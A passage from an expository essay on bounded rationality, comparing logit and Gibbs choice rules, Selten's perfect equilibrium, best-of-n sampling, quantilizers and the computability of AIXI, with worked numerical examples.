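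The selection can also depend on who gains resources faster. Suppose that matching on A gives Ann utility 2 and Ben 1, matching on B gives Ann 1 and Ben 2, and a mismatch gives both 0. If they have the same β and uniform priors, the path splits in three at β ≈ 1.37, so this is one of the exceptional games in which it selects no equilibrium. If Ann's β is always twice Ben's, the path leads to A, her favourite. If Ben's is always twice hers, it leads to B. But doubling Ann's β has the same effect as doubling her utilities, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves the unit of each person's utility open. Changing these units can therefore change which equilibrium the path leads to, even though it doesn't change the set of Nash equilibria. Determining which equilibrium perfectly rational players reach as a limit of bounded ones thus requires a comparison between the players that expected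 utility theory does not supply.

### An equilibrium that bounded players never approach

Now let matching on A pay both players 1 and let everything else pay nothing. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching alone. But A is worth p and B is worth 0, so with uniform priors

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βp))

The right-hand side is never below ½, so both players choose A at least half the time at every β, and p tends to 1. With other priors, the probability of A never falls below its prior value, so as long as the prior gives A positive probability, no logit equilibrium approaches the state in which both choose B.

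Such exclusions depend on exact ties. In this game, A and B are equally good against a player who always chooses B. If matching on B had a payoff of 0.01, the tie would disappear, and a logit equilibrium close to B would exist for β above about 765. In a general argument that van Damme sets out, John Harsanyi subtracts from each player's utility a small penalty that grows logarithmically as any option's probability approaches zero. In almost all games, as the penalty shrinks, each Nash equilibrium is the limit of exactly one path of solutions. Harsanyi's penalty is proportional, up to a constant, to the divergence of the uniform distribution from P, whereas the information cost uses the divergence of P from the prior. His argument carries over to the information cost, so in almost all games every Nash equilibrium is a limit of logit equilibria.

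Ties are still common when players move in turn, because two plans have the same expected utility if they differ only in what a player would do at a point that nobody reaches.

### Selten's mistakes

One of van Damme's examples can be read as a story about two firms. If a newcomer stays out of a market, it gets 1 and the established firm gets 3. If the newcomer enters, the established firm can share the market, which gives the newcomer 3 and the established firm 1, or start a price war, which leaves both with 0. In one Nash equilibrium, the newcomer stays out because the established firm plans to respond to entry with a price war. This plan doesn't lower the established firm's payoff as long as the newcomer stays out, but if the newcomer did enter, the established firm would rather share the market and get 1 than fight and get 0.

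In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten ruled out such plans by requiring a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that is a complete game in its own right. *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (Selten, 1975) found that this was not enough, because difficulties remain at other points that the players never reach. If players never make mistakes, their choices at those points don't affect their expected utility. Selten's solution was to let players make mistakes with a small probability, and then let that probability go to zero. According to van Damme, Selten concluded that a theory of rational behaviour cannot be developed without allowing for irrational behaviour. A completely rational player then has to be understood as the limit of players who are slightly less than rational.

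*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) gives a modern form of the construction. In a perturbed game, players choose optimally, except that they must give every option at every decision point at least some small positive probability. A perfect equilibrium is the limit of Nash equilibria along some sequence of perturbed games in which all these minimum probabilities shrink to zero. Selten proved that every finite game has one, provided players never forget what they knew or did.

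In the market example, the newcomer now sometimes enters by mistake, so planning a price war lowers the established firm's expected profit, and the firm drops the plan. In the game where players gain only if both choose A, the other player sometimes chooses A by mistake, which makes A strictly better than B. Selten's test and the logit limit give the same result for that game.

Selten's model and the Gibbs model can also give different results, because the mistakes have different causes. Selten's players know exactly what is best but slip when they act, and his model allows any pattern of slips that becomes rare enough. Gibbs players err because they deliberate too little, so they are less likely to make worse mistakes. *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games* accepts that it is consistent to blame every deviation on slips by otherwise perfectly rational players, but doubts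 that this is empirically plausible.

Another of van Damme's games, with one payoff filled in, shows what the pattern of mistakes can do. Ann chooses between stopping, which pays both players 2, and two ways of going on, t and b. At the same time, Ben chooses l or r, with these payoffs (Ann's first):

| | Ben chooses l | Ben chooses r |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Ann chooses t | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
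| Ann chooses b | 0, 1 | 0, 3 |

If Ann stops and Ben chooses r, neither can gain by switching. Ben's choice matters only if Ann goes on by mistake, and r is then better for him if more than a third of her mistakes are b. Selten's definition allows a sequence in which half of her mistakes are b, so this equilibrium meets it. But b always gives Ann at least 1 less than t, so if she is a Gibbs player with a uniform prior, she chooses t at least exp(β) times as often as b. Once β exceeds log 2, less than a third of her mistakes are b, and Ben chooses l more often than r. As β grows, logit equilibria therefore cannot approach the state in which Ann stops and Ben chooses r.

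In 1978, Roger Myerson proposed a stricter version of Selten's test, called proper equilibrium, in which a mistake that lowers a player's payoff more must become infinitely rarer than one that lowers it less. The Gibbs formula has this property whenever the difference between the two losses does not shrink towards zero. Such restrictions matter because, as Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove, quantal response equilibrium can fit any pattern of behaviour in any game with simultaneous moves if the errors need not follow a specific formula such as the logit.

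An equilibrium can also pass the logit test and fail Selten's. Suppose Ben gets 1 from D and 0 from C, whatever Ann does. Ann can be careful, which always gives her 1, or careless, which gives her 1 if Ben chooses D and 0 if he chooses C. In Selten's perturbed games, Ben sometimes chooses C by mistake, so Ann is careful as often as the rules allow, and in the limit she always is. With logit errors and uniform priors, Ben chooses C with probability 1/(1 + exp(β)), which is also Ann's expected gain from being careful. Her choice depends on this gain multiplied by β. The product tends to zero as β grows, because Ben's mistakes become rare faster than Ann becomes sensitive to payoffs. She is therefore careful 57% of the time at β = 1, 50.8% at β = 5 and half the time in the limit.

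Players can also differ in how they treat their own future mistakes. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, describe an agent that can take a payoff of 1 at once or move on to a second choice between 1 and 0. In Selten's perturbed games, the agent might slip at the second choice, so it takes 1 at once. In quasi-perfect equilibrium, a variant of Selten's concept, each player ignores its own later slips, so both moves are acceptable. Blume and Meier find this odd and propose that players allow for their own future slips but treat them as infinitely less likely than other players' slips.

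The logit approach gives two further answers here. The free energy includes the information needed at the second choice, so with uniform priors the agent takes 1 at once two thirds of the time in the limit. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998), McKelvey and Palfrey's extension of their model to sequential games, includes the later errors but not the information needed to avoid them. The expected loss from moving on is then 1/(1 + exp(β)), which again vanishes too fast to affect the choice, so the agent takes 1 at once only half the time in the limit.

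The agent earns 1 in all these limits and never makes a mistake that lowers its payoff. The limits differ in what the agent does when its options tie, as the one-agent limits did when a plan had several optimal policies. Ties matter more in a game, because what one player does in a tie can determine what is best for another.

### When players pay for information about the world

So far the players have known the payoffs and have needed resources only to deliberate. They may also have to learn about the world, as the commuter did with the departure board. Suppose many investors must decide whether to back a project of unknown quality θ. Backing it pays θ + n − 1, where n is the share of investors who back it, and staying out pays 0. If everyone knows θ and it lies between 0 and 1, there are two pure-strategy equilibria, one in which all invest and one in which none do.

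A little uncertainty can remove this multiplicity. Van Damme notes that when players observe the game itself with some noise, even some strict equilibria, in which any player would lose by switching alone, do not survive as the noise shrinks to zero. One might expect a small information cost to have the same effect.

*Coordination with Flexible Information Acquisition* (Ming Yang, 2015) shows that several equilibria can survive as the penalty on information becomes small. Players choose what to learn, and the penalty is proportional to mutual information, which takes no account of how similar two states are. The rule "invest exactly when the quality θ is at least k" therefore uses at most log 2, or 0.693 nats, for any k, even though it separates a quality just below k from one just above it. As the penalty per nat falls to zero, so does the penalty for using this rule. If everyone else follows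 it, an investor who invests just below k does so alone and gets about k − 1, which is negative, and one who doesn't invest just above k gives up about k. So any k between 0 and 1 can be the common threshold in the limit.

In *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice*, Stephen Morris and Yang consider information costs that make such a jump infinitely costly, since nobody can perfectly distinguish states that are arbitrarily close together. The probability of investing then has to rise continuously from about 0 to about 1 in a narrow band around k. Suppose one investor shifts her whole rule down by a tiny amount δ, and this hardly changes its information cost. She now invests slightly more often at every quality in the band, where the share of others who invest rises from about 0 to about 1. Weighted by how much her own probability changes, that share averages ½, so the shift gains her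 about δ(k + ½ − 1), or δ(k − ½). She therefore moves her rule down if k is above ½ and up if k is below ½, which leaves k = ½ as the only possible equilibrium. Morris and Yang prove that under these conditions only one equilibrium remains as the cost goes to zero.

In both models the investors end up almost perfectly informed at almost no cost. How they use that information still depends on how hard it was to tell neighbouring states apart on the way to the limit.

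### Rational players who cannot predict each other

In a Nash equilibrium, players maximise their payoffs and correctly predict how the others will choose. Dean Foster and Peyton Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) examines whether players could learn to make such predictions.

Foster and Young take a two-player zero-sum game, such as matching pennies, in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their options. They change each player's payoffs by small random amounts, drawn once from a continuous range. Players know their own payoffs but not their opponent's. They play the game for ever, maximise expected utility exactly, and predict each other from the actions they have observed. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of their forecasts for the next round goes to zero. Foster and Young prove that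 if the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs and with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict, and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. The result holds for any prior beliefs, any learning rule and any degree of patience.

The reason is easiest to see if the players care only about the current round. Suppose Ann, who wants to match, predicts that Ben will play tails and therefore plays tails for sure. If Ben predicts well, he expects this and plays heads, so Ann's prediction was wrong. For both to predict well, at least one of them, say Ben, must randomise. A perfectly rational player randomises only when two options have exactly the same expected utility. But after any finite history, Ben's forecast of Ann can take only finitely many values, none of which depends on his own random payoffs, so the probability that these payoffs make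 him exactly indifferent at one of those values is zero. For patient players, a longer proof shows that good predictions would require both players to randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires payoffs that have probability zero.

Harsanyi had already used small random variations in payoffs in 1973 to defend equilibria in which players randomise. In his model, each player always has a definite best option, but opponents cannot see which it is. As the variations shrink, the opponents' beliefs approach the original equilibrium. Those beliefs are correct on average over all the payoffs a player might have. In Foster and Young's model, players repeatedly meet the same opponent, whose payoffs never change, and the averaged forecast is wrong for almost every such opponent.

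The theorem undermines the assumption that rational players who don't know all the payoffs will learn to predict each other just by watching. It doesn't count against maximisation itself, because both players choose optimally, given their forecasts, in every round. It also leaves open whether the long-run frequencies of play converge to equilibrium. Foster and Young point out that if each player best-responds to the opponent's past frequencies, then in games like matching pennies the long-run frequencies converge to the Nash equilibrium, even though the players' forecasts for the next round keep failing. And if the players know all the payoffs and the equilibrium is unique, they can work it out without learning anything.

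The proof relies on exact indifference, which Gibbs players do not need in order to randomise. In the coin game from the start of this section, both players have correct forecasts at every finite β, namely the probabilities in the logit equilibrium. But the forecasts have to become more accurate as β grows. Ben's log-odds of showing heads are β(1 − 2p), where p is his estimate of how often Ann does. Even if Ann's true probability stayed fixed near one half, his estimate after n rounds would typically be off by 0.5/√n, which shifts his log-odds by β/√n. To keep that shift to 0.1, he needs about 100β² rounds, which is 40,000 at β = 20 and 4 million at β = 200. The effect of his estimation error disappears if the number of rounds grows while β stays fixed, but if β grows while the number of rounds stays fixed, any error eventually makes him choose one side of the coin with near certainty, as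 Foster and Young's players do.

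## Do other ways of limiting an agent lead to the same ideal?

The Gibbs formula gives one path from the prior to perfect choice, but there are others. An agent can draw several options from its prior and take the best, pick at random from the best tenth of its prior, or accept anything nearly as good as the best. If all these rules lead to the perfectly rational agent in the limit, the fact that the Gibbs rule does too is weak evidence in its favour.

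### Three other rules

In best-of-n choice, the agent draws n options independently from Q and takes the one with the highest utility. In the three-option example, it chooses A if any draw is A, so P(A) = 1 − 0.9ⁿ, and it chooses C only if every draw is C, so P(C) = 0.6ⁿ. At n = 1 the agent follows its prior. At n = 4 it chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.344, 0.527 and 0.130, and as n grows P(A) tends to 1. If A and B tie and the agent picks at random among its best draws, its choice probabilities for A and B tend to the restricted prior, 0.25 and 0.75, as in the Gibbs limit. If it instead chooses A whenever it draws both, P(A) tends to 1.

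An agent can instead rank the options by utility, keep the top ones that together make up a fraction q of the prior probability, and draw from those in proportion to the prior. With q = 0.2, it keeps all of A's prior probability of 0.1 and 0.1 of B's, so it chooses each half the time. At q = 1 it follows the prior, and at any q up to 0.1 it always chooses A. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed this rule and called an agent that follows it a quantilizer. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, notes that Taylor orders tied options arbitrarily. If A and B tie, an agent with a small enough q therefore always chooses whichever it ranked first.

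Taylor stopped short of the maximum for safety rather than for lack of resources. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a utility function may omit something its designers care about. For example, a machine told only to make money on the stock market might cause a crash. A quantilizer chooses any option with at most 1/q times its prior probability, so the expected harm from anything the utility function leaves out is at most 1/q times what it would be under the prior, or ten times when q = 0.1.

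Braun and Ortega (2014), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality and ε-Optimality*, discuss an older model in which the agent accepts any option whose expected utility is within ε of the best. At ε = 0 only the best options qualify, and when ε is large enough every option does. The model doesn't specify how the agent chooses among acceptable options, so a large ε need not return the agent to the prior. It does if the agent draws from the prior until it finds an acceptable option, which is satisficing with an aspiration level of max U − ε. Under this rule, the agent in the example chooses A with probability 0.25 and B with probability 0.75 when ε = 0.2, and always chooses A when ε is smaller. The rule is close to Taylor's, but its cut-off is a fixed utility instead of a fixed share of the prior.

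### A comparison at equal information

Suppose that utility is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the prior. Simple integrals give the information each rule uses and its expected utility, written E:

| Rule | Nats used | Expected utility E |
|---|---|---|
| Top fraction q | log(1/q) | 1 − q/2 |
| Best of n | log n − (n − 1)/n | n/(n + 1) |
| Gibbs | βE − log[(exp(β) − 1)/β] | 1/(1 − exp(−β)) − 1/β |

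Best of four uses 0.636 nats, as do the top-fraction rule at q ≈ 0.529 and the Gibbs rule at β ≈ 4.92. The next table matches the three rules in this way for several values of n.

| n | Nats used by all three | Top fraction | Best of n | Gibbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.588 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.735 | 0.800 | 0.804 |
| 10 | 1.403 | 0.877 | 0.9091 | 0.9095 |
| 100 | 3.615 | 0.9865 | 0.9901 | 0.9901 |

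The Gibbs rule must be at least as good in every row, because it maximises expected utility for any given number of nats.

Best-of-n is nevertheless very close. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) compares the rules by win rate, the probability that the chosen option beats a fresh draw from the prior, which here equals expected utility. The gap is largest at n = 2, at just under one percentage point. According to *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), best-of-n multiplies the prior density of option x by n·F(x)ⁿ⁻¹, where F(x) is the prior probability of drawing something no better than x. This equals n·exp((n − 1) log F(x)), so with continuous utilities a best-of-n agent is exactly a Gibbs agent with β = n − 1 and log F in place of U. The gap is small because F equals U here, and log U is almost the same as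 U − 1 when U is near 1.

When both rules use the same large amount of information, the top-fraction rule's shortfall from the maximum is still about 36% greater than the Gibbs rule's, because the top-fraction rule treats everything above the cut-off alike.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that log n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the information that best-of-n uses when the options are discrete. In the three-option example, best of four uses 0.522 nats and has an expected utility of 0.765. With the same amount of information, the Gibbs rule has an expected utility of 0.766, and the top-fraction rule, at q = 0.45, has 0.756.

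### Counting draws reverses the order

The comparison depends on measuring effort in nats. Suppose instead that the agent can find options only by drawing from its prior, and that it makes T draws on average. Option x then turns up T·Q(x) times on average, so the agent can't choose it with probability above T·Q(x). The best policy under this cap gives each of the top options as much probability as the cap allows, until none is left for the rest. This is the top-fraction rule with q = 1/T. *when to use quantilization* lists this optimality result among those Taylor proved.

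With four draws on average, an agent that accepts the first option from the top quarter has an expected utility of 0.875. An agent that takes the best of four has 0.800. A Gibbs agent that uses rejection sampling can reach only β ≈ 3.92 and has 0.765. This ranking is the reverse of the ranking at equal information.

The agent also needs different knowledge for each rule. To accept anything in the top quarter, it must know where the top quarter begins, and to use rejection sampling, it must know the highest utility or an upper bound on it. For best-of-n, it only needs to compare the options it draws. If the agent must draw exactly n options and choose one of them, no rule can beat choosing the best.

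Because best-of-n and the top-fraction rule use only the ranking of the options, doubling every utility doesn't affect the agent's choice. This avoids the problem that arose in games, where the equilibrium players reach could depend on the units of their utilities. But for a given n or q, the agent also tries no harder when the stakes rise.

The two rules also handle heavy-tailed utility better than the Gibbs formula, which fails at every positive β in the earlier heavy-tailed example. In that example, the top tenth of the prior has an expected utility of 4.0, and this falls smoothly to the prior's 1.37 as q rises from 0.1 to 1. Best-of-n also works, because it multiplies the probability of an option by at most n.

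*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) combines two limits on the agent. The agent draws n options from its prior, then picks one with probability proportional to exp(βU). If n grows while β stays fixed, the distribution of its choices approaches the Gibbs distribution, and the divergence between them shrinks like 1/n. If β grows while n stays fixed, the agent approaches best-of-n, which picks the best of the n draws, so an agent with only four draws falls short of perfect choice however large its β. Perfect choice requires both n and β to grow, and a single resource parameter cannot represent a shortage of each.

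### Is the Gibbs agent ε-optimal?

Braun and Ortega ask whether the Gibbs rule agrees with the simpler idea of accepting anything within ε of the best. They prove that the expected utility of a Gibbs agent is within

ε = (1/β) log [1/Q(x*)]

of the maximum, where x* is a best option. With a uniform prior, this is the slower of Weed's two bounds. Braun and Ortega note that models of this kind usually set ε arbitrarily, whereas here β and the prior determine it.

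The bound applies to the average, not to each choice. Braun and Ortega also write that, for large enough β, any decision taken is within ε of the optimum, but that doesn't follow. In the three-option example at β = 20, ε is 0.115, yet the agent chooses B, which is 0.2 worse than A, about 5% of the time. An agent that accepts only options within 0.115 of the best would never choose B.

Their other result concerns an opponent who removes some of the options after the agent has fixed its probabilities. The agent then chooses among the remaining options with its probabilities rescaled. On average, a Gibbs agent still comes within (1/β) log [1/Q(x)] of the best remaining option x. If the opponent removes A from the example at β = 20, the Gibbs agent chooses B over C with odds of more than four million to one. An agent that always chooses A, such as a quantilizer with q = 0.1, gives every other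 option probability zero, so its probabilities can't be rescaled.

### Other penalties

We can also change the penalty while keeping the form of the free energy, which is expected utility minus a penalty divided by β. Gottwald and Braun allow a large class of penalties, defined using what they call elementary computations. An elementary computation moves probability from a less likely option to a more likely one. It is the reverse of a transfer of income from a richer person to a poorer one, which economists say reduces inequality as long as it doesn't overshoot and create a larger gap in the other direction. If a series of elementary computations turns one distribution into another, the second has less uncertainty, and every penalty in the class must be higher for it.

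If the prior is uneven, Gottwald and Braun divide the options into equally likely cells and apply the idea to the cells. In the three-option example, A has one cell, B has three and C has six, each with a prior probability of 0.1. At β = 5, the Gibbs rule raises the probability of A's cell to 0.466 and of each B cell to 0.172, and lowers that of each C cell to 0.003.

Some distributions are not comparable. With a uniform prior over three options, no chain of steps connects (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) with (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) in either direction. Which of them requires more computation can therefore depend on which admissible penalty is used. For example, the sum of P² is higher for the first, and the sum of 1/P² is higher for the second.

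Both ends of the scale are nevertheless the same for a very wide range of penalties, whether or not they involve a logarithm. Let C(R) be the penalty for policy R, with C(Q) = 0 for the prior Q and a positive penalty for every other policy. An agent that maximises expected utility minus C/β could have chosen R, so its expected utility is at least that of R minus C(R)/β. As β grows, C(R)/β shrinks to zero, so in the limit the agent does at least as well as any policy with a finite penalty. The agent could also have kept to its prior, so its penalty is at most β times the expected utility it gains by deliberating. As β falls to zero, so does the penalty, and with finitely many options and a continuous penalty, the agent's policy must approach the prior.

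The penalties differ in how the agent gets from one end to the other. Take half the squared distance from a uniform prior, ½ Σ (P(x) − 1/N)², and suppose the agent always chooses the best option. If it moves a small probability δ to an option that is worse by Δ, it loses δΔ in expected utility and reduces the penalty term by (δ − δ²)/β. The move is never worthwhile if

βΔ ≥ 1

and because the objective is concave, no larger change is worthwhile either. The agent therefore chooses perfectly as soon as β times the gap between the best and second-best utility reaches 1. For utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0 that happens at β = 5. With the uneven prior of the example and the squared distance from it, the agent gives up C completely at β = 1 and B at β = 6.

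A Gibbs agent never becomes perfectly rational at a finite β, because its penalty is infinitely steep at zero probability. Moving a tiny probability δ to an option that had none reduces the penalty by about δ log(1/δ) nats, and for any finite β this outweighs the loss δΔ once δ is small enough.

Another admissible penalty is the reversed divergence, D(Q‖P), which Gottwald and Braun call the Burg relative entropy. With this penalty, the probability of an option y that is worse than the best by Δ shrinks only like Q(y)/(βΔ). In the three-option example at β = 100, the agent fails to choose A about 2% of the time, while a Gibbs agent fails about six times in a billion. So the penalty determines whether the agent reaches perfect choice at a finite β, approaches it exponentially fast, or approaches it slowly.

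The limits also differ if A and B tie. The last column below gives the probabilities of A and B in that case, and the other columns refer to the original example.

| Rule | Follows the prior | Always chooses A | Limit if A and B tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs | β = 0 | only as β → ∞ | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| Best of n, random pick among best draws | n = 1 | only as n → ∞ | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| Top fraction | q = 1 | q ≤ 0.1 | always the one ranked first |
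| Within ε, drawn from the prior | ε ≥ 1 | ε < 0.2 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| Squared distance | β = 0 | β ≥ 6 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| D(Q‖P) | β = 0 | only as β → ∞ | 0.25 and 0.75 |

### What the logarithm has in its favour

Many rules lead to the same maximum, which gives some support to the perfectly rational agent, since its choices (apart from ties) don't depend on which limitation we remove. But this doesn't favour one rule over another. Someone who defends the Gibbs formula because it yields expected utility maximisation as β grows could defend the squared distance in the same way.

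A defender can reply that the logarithmic cost has justifications that don't depend on the limit, such as the cost axioms. Gottwald and Braun prove that, among their admissible penalties, only multiples of the Kullback–Leibler divergence give the same total when the agent divides a decision into steps. The sum of (P − Q)²/Q, for instance, is 7 if the agent picks one of eight equally likely options directly, but totals 3 if it halves the set three times. An agent that can choose its own steps would halve the set, and its total would equal the information in bits. Gottwald and Braun regard the divergence as a minimal cost. Confirming this would require writing other penalties as a multiple of the divergence plus a remainder that is never negative, and they leave open which penalties allow this.

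Additivity also matters for plans. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 multiplies the probability of an option by at most 10, but if it applies the rule separately at each of three steps, it can multiply the probability of a whole plan by 1,000. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

The Gibbs formula is also useful when the agent must choose before it learns the utilities, even if an opponent sets them. Braun and Ortega point out that if the agent updates its probabilities by the formula after each round, using its current probabilities as the prior, it is following a hedging method that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire analysed. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, there are ten options, and the best single option earns 600 in total, the method guarantees a total of about 549 at β = 0.1 but only 20 at β = 5. This argument therefore supports the formula but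 not the limit of large β.

These are good reasons to use the logarithm for an agent that can divide its task freely, or whose procedure we don't know. But there are independent reasons to use other rules. For an agent that can only draw from its prior, the top-fraction rule gets more utility from the same average number of draws. Carey proves that Taylor's rule also gives the best guarantee when whatever the utility function omits could be arbitrarily bad but only boundedly good. If it could be arbitrarily good but only boundedly bad, the best guarantee comes from either following the prior or maximising. Which rule suits an agent therefore depends on what limits it and what it is trying to guard against, and the limit of perfect choice doesn't determine either.

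## Can an agent that must compute approach the ideal?

All the choice rules so far assume that the agent knows an option's utility as soon as it considers that option. Ortega and colleagues explicitly assume that evaluating a utility takes a constant number of steps. The information cost then covers only the change from the prior policy to the choice distribution. It leaves out the work of calculating an option's consequences and their value, and of deciding how long to keep calculating.

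Measuring a decision by the information it requires can leave out how hard that information is to compute. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe a choice between a guaranteed payoff of 0.6 and a ticket that pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. With an even prior over the digit, always choosing the better option requires log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats of information. The amount would be the same if the ticket paid the tenth digit, which anyone can look up, whereas calculating the 10¹⁰⁰th is probably beyond any computer.

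If we set the ticket's utility to its true value, a Gibbs agent with β = 1 takes the ticket 60% of the time if the digit is 1 and 35% of the time if it is 0. Anyone who watched it choose a hundred times could infer the digit. So even an agent with a small β, far from the limit, would have to do a calculation that no real agent can do. We could instead set the ticket's utility to 0.5, since nobody can predict the digit. The agent would then sensibly lean towards the certain 0.6, but standard probability theory does not supply the 0.5.

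### Deciding how long to think

Adding a penalty for this work to the agent's objective starts the regress described in the opening section, because weighing that penalty takes further work. If the first level of deliberation carries a penalty of 0.1 and each further level carries half the penalty of the one before, the total is only 0.2, and the agent can ignore all but the first few levels. If the penalty never shrinks from one level to the next, the total is infinite. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to get harder at each level, and they conclude that an agent can never fully account for its own resources for deliberation.

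The formal version of their way out, the unforeseen interruption, uses a list of possible penalties, C₁, C₂ and so on. The agent computes the best option for U − C₁, then for U − C₂, and continues in order of increasing penalty. Nature has already picked one penalty from the list, but the agent doesn't know which, and the computation stops when it reaches that penalty.

An observer can then describe the choice as a trade-off between utility and cost, but any choice maximises U − C for some penalty C, such as one that falls heavily on every other option. Ortega and colleagues remark that one can construct an objective for any given policy. The trade-off is the free energy only if the penalty has the form of the information cost, and that depends on which computation is interrupted. If an agent draws options from its prior and keeps the best one so far, interrupting it after n draws gives best-of-n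 choice, which is close to the Gibbs formula but differs from it. Interruption therefore ends the regress but does not by itself lead to the free energy.

The economist Barton Lipman took a different approach in his 1991 paper *How to Decide How to Decide How to...*. He treated each level as a choice among ways of making the choice below it, and asked when this hierarchy has a limit. Under suitable conditions it does, and a single optimisation problem can then represent all the levels. The idea of an agent that deliberates optimally is therefore consistent, but the agent still has no procedure for solving the limiting problem.

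In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) have a designer, rather than the agent, decide how the agent should think. The designer picks the program that performs best among those a given machine can run, and the agent runs it. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so there is a best one. But the designer still has to find it, which Oesterheld and colleagues point out is hard in general, so the regress now arises for the designer instead of the agent.

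### Guesses that eventually settle

An agent that cannot calculate the best choice in a given time might still approach that choice by calculating for longer and longer. Suppose options A and B are both worth 1 unless a certain computer program halts. If the program halts at step n and prints 0, A is worth only 1 − 2^(−n). If it halts at step n and prints 1, B is worth only 1 − 2^(−n).

An agent can calculate both utilities as precisely as it likes by running the program for long enough. Thirty steps give their values to within a billionth. The agent can just as easily choose an option within 0.001 of the best, because if the program has not halted after ten steps, the utilities of A and B differ by less than 0.0005.

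Yet no program can choose a best option in every decision of this kind. If a program F could, we could write a second program that runs F on the decision about the second program itself, then prints 0 if F chooses A and 1 if F chooses B. Whichever option F chose would be the worse one.

A program can, however, produce guesses that are eventually right. It first guesses A, runs the program in question, and switches to B if that program halts and prints 0. The guess changes at most once. A problem is called limit computable if a program can keep revising its answer so that, from some point on, the answer stays correct or, if it is a number, as close to the correct one as we like. We need not know when that point has come, and if the problem is not computable in the ordinary sense, there is no general method for finding out. If a program could calculate a time by which the guess had settled,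 we could wait until then and read off the answer.

The Gibbs formula produces a similar sequence in this example. At any finite β, small errors in the utilities cause only small errors in the choice probabilities, so a program can calculate the probabilities to any accuracy. With an even prior and β = 20, thirty steps are enough to calculate P(A) to within a hundred-millionth. As β grows, P(A) tends to 0 if the program in the example prints 0, tends to 1 if it prints 1, and stays at ½ if it runs for ever. No program can determine the limit in every case. One option becomes noticeably more probable only when β is around 2ⁿ, and no program can work out that value either.

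The agent's expected utility, however, is within (log 2)/β of the maximum at every β. So the agent can know how close its expected utility is to the ideal, but not how close its choice is.

### AIXI

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI as an ideal agent for an unknown world. At each step it takes one of finitely many actions and receives one of finitely many percepts, each including a reward between 0 and 1. It considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) works out how far this agent is from being computable.

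Their proof that AIXI isn't computable uses self-reference, as the example above did. If AIXI were computable, some environment in its list could run a copy of it. This environment could give a reward of 0 as long as the agent did what AIXI does, and 1 at every step after the first departure. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from following its own policy. But AIXI initially gives this environment some positive weight w, and the weight stays at least w because the environment predicts every reward correctly. AIXI would therefore value a departure at w or more, so it would depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

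Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, since otherwise no ordinary computer can approach it and it cannot guide practical work. Whether AIXI is limit computable depends on how one defines it and on how exact its choices have to be. The table covers agents with an infinite horizon.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | limit computable | computable |
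| AIXI, revised definition | not computable, limit computability not settled | limit computable |
| AIXI, original definition | not limit computable | not limit computable |

The entries in the last row hold for at least one choice of the universal computer that sets AIXI's prior weights, and for small enough ε.

The two definitions differ in how they handle environments that may end. Hutter's original formula counts only rewards in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives 0.01 and is followed by an endless series of zeros. An agent that knew this and followed the original formula would take the 0.01. The formula is also hard to approximate, because running an environment for a finite time cannot show that it will never end. The revised definition counts every reward the agent receives. As the agent looks further ahead,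 the total can only grow, so a program can approach it from below.

The difference between the two columns comes from ties. Even an agent that knows its environment faces decisions like the one between A and B, where it can calculate both values to any precision and still never learn whether they are equal. If it only has to come within ε of the optimum, it can ignore rewards beyond a distant enough step, estimate each action's value to within a small error, and take the action with the highest estimate.

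AIXI has a further problem because the size of the errors in its approximations to the values is unknown. If it always picked the action that currently looked best, its guess might switch forever between two actions of equal value. It can avoid this by keeping its current guess until another action looks better by more than ε/2. Since the approximations converge, it then switches only finitely often and settles on an action at most ε/2 worse than the best. These losses add up over many steps, but their total stays below ε if the agent halves its tolerance at each step.

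Leike and Hutter also let ε shrink to zero over time, at any computable rate, so the agent's expected future reward approaches the optimum. They call the restriction to nearly optimal choices "not very restrictive", which seems right as far as utility is concerned.

But limit computability is a weak property for an agent that has to act. At each step, AIXI's approximation would have to wait for its guess to settle before acting, and it has no general way to tell when the guess has settled. A machine that stops after an hour at each step might act on a guess that was about to change. The theorem gives no bound on how much the machine would lose by stopping early, and a program whose first trillion guesses are nonsense can still be right in the limit. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another limit-computable agent, whose average performance over time approaches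 the best possible in every environment of the class, but it has the same problem.

### Beliefs before the calculation is finished

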